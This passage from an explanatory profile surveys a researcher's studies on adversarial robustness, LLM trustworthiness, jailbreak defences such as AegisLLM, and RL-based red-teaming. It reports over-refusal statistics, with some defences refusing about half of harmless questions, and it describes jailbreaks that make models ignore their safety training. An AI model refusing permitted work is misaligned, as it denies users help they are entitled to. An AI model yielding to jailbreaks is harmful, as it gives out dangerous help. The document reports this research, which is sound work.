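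The close match between human performance and the formula is suggestive, but there is little evidence behind it. All three people tested belonged to the research team, and the attacks targeted the model, not them. Their answers also helped decide which images counted as valid, so some of the rise in the human score results from that selection. The 90% ceiling is an extrapolation for one family of networks and one kind of training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), by an outside group, cites both scaling papers for the narrower conclusion that scale alone isn't a full solution, at least for images.

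The 73.71% model still ranked first in April 2026 on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test. A modified version of it scored 75.28% against the standard set of attacks but only 73.10% against a stronger one, so it ranked second. Another defence on the leaderboard fell much further, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reached a higher score, 76.63%, without training on attacked images (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Their network contains units that behave like coupled oscillators and pull each other back towards a consistent state when a few are disturbed. Because the network starts from random internal states, they used a version of the attacks designed for randomised models, so the score isn't directly comparable with 73.71%. The network is also less accurate on clean images than the large adversarially trained models.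 Still, the result supports Bartoldson and colleagues' argument that progress would need better architectures and training methods instead of more scale.

### Thinking for longer

Models can also use extra computation when they answer, for instance by reasoning at length first. OpenAI researchers had found that this helped a model resist many text attacks, but it helped much less with images. On a set of attacked photographs, the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest reasoning level shown.

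In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed as an explanation that extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles something in the model's training data. Otherwise the model misperceives the image and reasons from that mistake. One model without adversarial training described an attacked picture of a water bird as a person swimming, and further reasoning from that description would not identify the bird. Bartoldson led the work and proposed the hypothesis. Kailkhura suggested studying how attacks differ between models of different robustness and helped design the experiments.

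They compared three related models that answer questions about images. Kailkhura and Bartoldson had helped build the most robust of them, Delta2. In one test, the models chose among 30 labels for each attacked photograph, with or without reasoning first. In another, the attacker adjusted an image step by step until the model gave a wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The researchers repeated a helpful sentence in the prompt up to five times during this second test.

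| Model | Adversarial training | Correct on attacked photographs, without → with reasoning | Attack steps needed, no repeats → five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 38.0% → 44.5% | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| FARE | Light | 56.0% → 65.5% | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Delta2 | Heavy | 62.0% → 73.0% | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The attack-step results fit the hypothesis well. When the researchers allowed only smaller alterations, FARE also benefited more, rising from 18.8 steps to 27.2. The test is rather artificial, though. In the example they show, the attacker wants the model to call a football a cube, and the repeated sentence describes the football as round, so the prompt already contains the correct answer.

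McDonald and colleagues report a significant benefit from reasoning on the photographs for FARE and Delta2 but not for LLaVA. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only 200 photographs, LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points isn't clearly different from FARE's 9.5. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points, neither significant, which at least suggests that size doesn't substitute for adversarial training.

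The most practical result came from a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of words of reasoning barely helped it with attacked photographs until the team gave its image-processing component some light adversarial training. After that, longer reasoning clearly helped. But some versions of the model that started out more accurate on attacked images gained little from extra reasoning, so the most robust models don't always benefit most. McDonald and colleagues think training had already achieved most of the possible gain in those versions, which were also less accurate on clean images.

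## What has he found about language models, and what does he say about AI risk?

A large language model can fail in more ways than an image classifier. It can invent facts, leak a phone number, repeat a stereotype or explain how to make a bomb, so one accuracy score is little help in deciding whether to trust it. Kailkhura has worked on measuring and reducing these failures, and on making language models more capable. In 2024 he was one of many contributors to version 0.5 of the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark.

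### Sixteen models, six kinds of trust

*TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 language models, including ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on more than 30 datasets. Lehigh University led the study, and Kailkhura was one of 70 authors. Newer models have long since replaced the versions tested, so the scores are out of date.

After reviewing more than 600 papers, the team defined eight dimensions of trustworthiness and built tests for six:

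- **Truthfulness:** the model gives facts and admits its limits.
- **Safety:** it resists manipulation and requests for dangerous help.
- **Fairness:** it avoids stereotypes and discrimination.
- **Robustness:** it copes with unusual or unexpected input.
- **Privacy:** it doesn't reveal sensitive information. One test used half a million emails from the Enron Corporation.
- **Machine ethics:** it can tell right from wrong.

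The other two are accountability (showing where an answer came from) and transparency (explaining how the model reached it). LLNL says in an article on the study that they are harder to measure because the models are so large and complex. Kailkhura later worked on a related problem, the origin of training data. He co-authored *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

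In the tests, most models refused to give out private information when told to follow a privacy policy, but the best model at identifying stereotypes was right only 65% of the time. More capable models were generally more trustworthy. Proprietary models usually did better than open ones, though a few open models came close. Kailkhura thought the companies' investment could explain the difference.

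Some models also refused harmless requests that they misclassified as harmful. This makes safety scores hard to interpret, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### What compression does to trust

Developers who compress a model usually check that it still answers ordinary questions well. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), including Kailkhura, Diffenderfer and Bartoldson, also checked whether compressed models were still trustworthy. They compressed three 13-billion-parameter models (two versions of Llama 2, and Vicuna) with five methods.

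Two of the methods were quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer than the usual 16 bits. The other three were forms of pruning that set two of every four parameters to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest parameters, Wanda also factors in the strength of the signal each parameter receives, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining parameters to make up for the loss. None of the methods retrained the model.

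The table shows how much scores changed, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the team halved the size of the chat version of Llama 2. The quantization row shows the larger of the changes from the two methods.

| Method | General knowledge | Ethics | Toxicity | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| SparseGPT pruning | −13.3 | −14.8 | −10.2 | −10.6 |
| Wanda pruning | −17.9 | −31.8 | −31.7 | −5.0 |
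| Magnitude pruning | −19.2 | −40.2 | −31.6 | −22.3 |

Quantization was clearly better than pruning, which was both harmful and erratic. With Vicuna, the pruning method Wanda raised the ethics score by 22 points but lowered the stereotype score by 38. In Kailkhura's earlier work, some kinds of pruning had made image classifiers more robust, but some of those require repeated retraining, which is usually too expensive for a large language model.

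Quantization still worked well at 4 bits, a quarter of the original size, and moderate quantization even improved some ethics and fairness scores. At 3 bits, several trust scores fell significantly while general performance held up. This is probably the study's most useful finding, because a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have missed the drop. Pruning damaged general knowledge so much that an ordinary test would have caught it.

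Other researchers have since studied newer kinds of compression. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which examined replacing large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones, still called the trade-off with trustworthiness "underexplored". *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) examined models trained to reason in fewer words. As with the older models, the damage depended heavily on the method. Shortening the reasoning usually made at least one kind of trustworthiness worse, but one training method kept an eight-billion-parameter model close to its original scores on all three kinds measured.

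### Safety training with 1,000 examples

Kailkhura's own later evaluations cover reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested five small models trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The smallest averaged 35.8% on four safety tests, while the ordinary chat version of the same size averaged 81.6%.

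Safety training can fix this, but it often makes a model worse at other things. The team, which included Kailkhura and Bartoldson, tried to limit the damage by using very few, very good examples. They built the dataset in five steps:

1. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left about 41,000.
2. They sorted the requests into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and wrote a safety policy for each.
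3. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the matching policy, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three.
5. They removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 were left.

Training an eight-billion-parameter model on these took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. Across the five models, the average safety score rose by 40 percentage points and the average reasoning score fell by 1.1. The results for the three smallest were:

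| Model size (parameters) | Safety, before → after | Ordinary chat version's safety | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8 → 90.3 | 81.6 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| 7 billion | 45.4 → 93.3 | 80.7 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| 8 billion | 55.7 → 94.6 | 85.0 | 56.3 → 55.2 |

Most of the improvement brought the reasoning models up to the level of ordinary chat models, and the last 10 points or so took them beyond it. The effect on reasoning also varied by model. The seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning score fell three points, though some of that may be noise, since one of the five tests had only 30 questions.

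In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), with Kailkhura as last author, isolated the part of alignment training that only changes a model's choice of words. This shallow part accounted for much of the training's effect, particularly on safety and toxicity, while tasks that needed reasoning relied on deeper changes. They could also transfer the shallow part from a small model to a larger one, or use it to restore a model's damaged alignment.

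### Guarding a model from outside

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put checks around it. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which Kailkhura and Bartoldson co-wrote, divides this work among four cooperating agents, which can all run on the same language model with different instructions.

An orchestrator checks whether the user's question touches on a forbidden subject. If the question seems safe, a responder answers it, and an evaluator then checks the question and answer together. If either check fails, a deflector refuses. In the paper's example, a user asks how to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The orchestrator lets the question through, but the answer sets out the stages of an attack, so the evaluator rejects it and the user gets a refusal.

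An automatic process improves the agents' instructions by trying different wordings on labelled examples. With Llama 3 as the underlying model, the orchestrator caught 74% of questions about hazardous knowledge with its original instructions and 98% with instructions improved using just 20 training examples.

The main test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. AegisLLM cut the harmfulness score from 0.078 to 0.038, the 51% improvement reported in the abstract. The team also measured how often each defence refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, the same over-caution that Huang and colleagues had noticed.

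| Defence | Jailbreak score (lower is better) | Harmless questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 85.8% | 7.1% |
| AegisLLM | 0.038 | 88.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.039 | 80.2% | 13.9% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0.022 | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Self-Reminders | 0.015 | 32.6% | 55.7% |

Several defences resisted jailbreaks better than AegisLLM, but they refused about half of the harmless questions. The closest alternative is Llama Guard, a separate model trained to spot harmful content. It resisted attacks almost as well as AegisLLM but refused 13.9% of the harmless questions, six percentage points more. The abstract gives 18–55% as the refusal rate of comparable methods, which leaves out Llama Guard. AegisLLM doesn't require retraining the underlying model, but an ordinary question takes at least three model calls instead of one.

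Against the 15 strongest attacks, AegisLLM refused 61% of harmful requests after it was given examples of five of the attacks. With examples of all 15, it refused 73%, so more than a quarter of the requests still got through.

The paper also reports "near-perfect unlearning" of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. On multiple-choice questions about biology, accuracy fell from 71% to 25%, the level of random guessing. The deflector picks an answer at random whenever the orchestrator flags a multiple-choice question, so flagging every question would produce that score. The knowledge is still in the model, and anyone who can run it without the agents can access that knowledge.

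Kailkhura has also worked on defences that change the model itself. In *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers of a network that tend to produce agreement in response to harmful requests. They made those layers produce more harmful text to expose their weaknesses, then trained the model to unlearn that text. This lowered the success rate of jailbreaks without making the model less useful on safe questions.

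### Faster training and hidden reasoning

Two of Kailkhura's 2025 papers are mainly about capability. Both appeared at a workshop on open science at that year's ICLR conference.

In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues aimed to speed up reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and learns to produce better ones. Kailkhura was the last author, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was a co-author. Standard methods learn only from answers written by the model's current version, so training has to pause while the model writes them.

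The team assigned the two jobs to separate processors. "Searcher" processors keep generating answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model and put them in a shared store. A "trainer" processor continuously trains the model on the stored answers and occasionally sends out an updated copy. In a system with 16 processors, 15 are searchers and one is the trainer.

Learning from outdated answers needs a suitable training objective. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to some question, $r(y)$ the answer's score and $\beta$ a setting that limits how far training can move the model. The aim is a new model $\pi$ with

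$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers were equally likely at first, one scores 1 and the other 0, and $\beta = 0.5$, then the better one should become $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The trainer reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. That difference can be calculated for any answer, no matter which version of the model wrote it.

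Training was at least four times faster than with standard methods, with results as good or better, on school mathematics, summarising posts to match human preferences, and red-teaming (searching for prompts that make another model produce harmful text). Red-teaming is a direct safety use of the method. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to find one successful attack and repeat it, while a model trained with this objective still produces some weaker answers and so finds a wider variety of attacks. The models were small, with about a billion parameters for the mathematics.

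The other paper changes how a model reasons. Most reasoning models use extra computation by writing more text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one that repeats part of its own network before producing each word. Two layers turn the text into a list of numbers, $e$. A block of four layers, $R$, then updates a hidden state $s$ again and again, starting from random values:

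$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

After the last repetition, two more layers turn the hidden state into a prediction of the next word. With 32 repetitions, the network runs $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers in sequence, though it has only eight distinct layers. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, so a user can choose a higher number for harder problems.

The team trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The model did better on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, as it repeated one block more times, up to the point where it used as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. The repeated block has 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 passes through it account for nearly all of the 50 billion. The model doesn't necessarily perform as well as one that size.

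Geiping and colleagues argue that this approach needs no special examples of written reasoning and may capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning. It also avoids the memory needed for very long texts. But *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), by other researchers, notes that each repetition adds delay and, with the usual way of storing intermediate results, takes more memory. Geiping and colleagues' design can reduce this memory use by sharing stored results between repetitions.

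### What he says about risk

Kailkhura has commented on AI risk in two LLNL articles, one about the 2024 studies and the other a profile of him. In the first, he said that "you can't look at one single aspect of trustworthiness" and have to consider all the metrics. His results support this well. The 3-bit models looked fine on general knowledge, and the defence with the best jailbreak score refused more than half of the harmless questions. But his advice leaves open how much over-refusal is worth accepting for better protection, and even *TrustLLM* left two of its eight dimensions unmeasured.

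LLNL's profile, paraphrasing Kailkhura, divides AI risks into intentional and unintentional ones. Adversaries may exploit AI systems, for example through cyberattacks or data poisoning, and users may misunderstand how a system works or where it is likely to fail. Kailkhura has studied attacks far more than misunderstandings. His work on uncertainty comes closest to addressing misunderstandings. For example, *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's uncertainty by giving more weight to the words that carry an answer's meaning than to filler. Warnings based on these estimates could help users, but the experiments tested the estimates, not whether people made better decisions with them.

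The two categories also leave out some failures. A model can repeat stereotypes or refuse harmless requests even when no attacker or confused user is involved.

Kailkhura said that "AI failures could behave in unfamiliar ways" and that people may be unprepared for the consequences unless they work on the problem now. He also said that questions about new risks become more important as AI becomes more capable. The reasoning models are a good example, since they were much better at mathematics than the ordinary chat versions and much less safe. But harmful answers are a familiar failure that researchers could already test for. His prediction seems to be about failures that nobody can test for yet, so his studies can't confirm it. He gave no example, probability or date in either article.

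He is still optimistic about the technology. In the article on the 2024 studies, he said he was "pretty confident that we will improve powerful AI models" and solve key scientific problems with them. *STAR-1* is evidence that models can be improved, because a small amount of training made several of them much safer with little loss of reasoning ability. His work on attacked images is less encouraging, since it predicted a ceiling on robustness that more computing power alone wouldn't raise.

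The evidence on science is thinner. His work on new molecules is promising but narrow. He also co-wrote *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a method for evaluating AI models as research assistants.

He also said, "We need to be proactive and move quickly." He had just discussed both the responsibility to make AI safe and the scientific problems it could solve, so he may have meant either or both.
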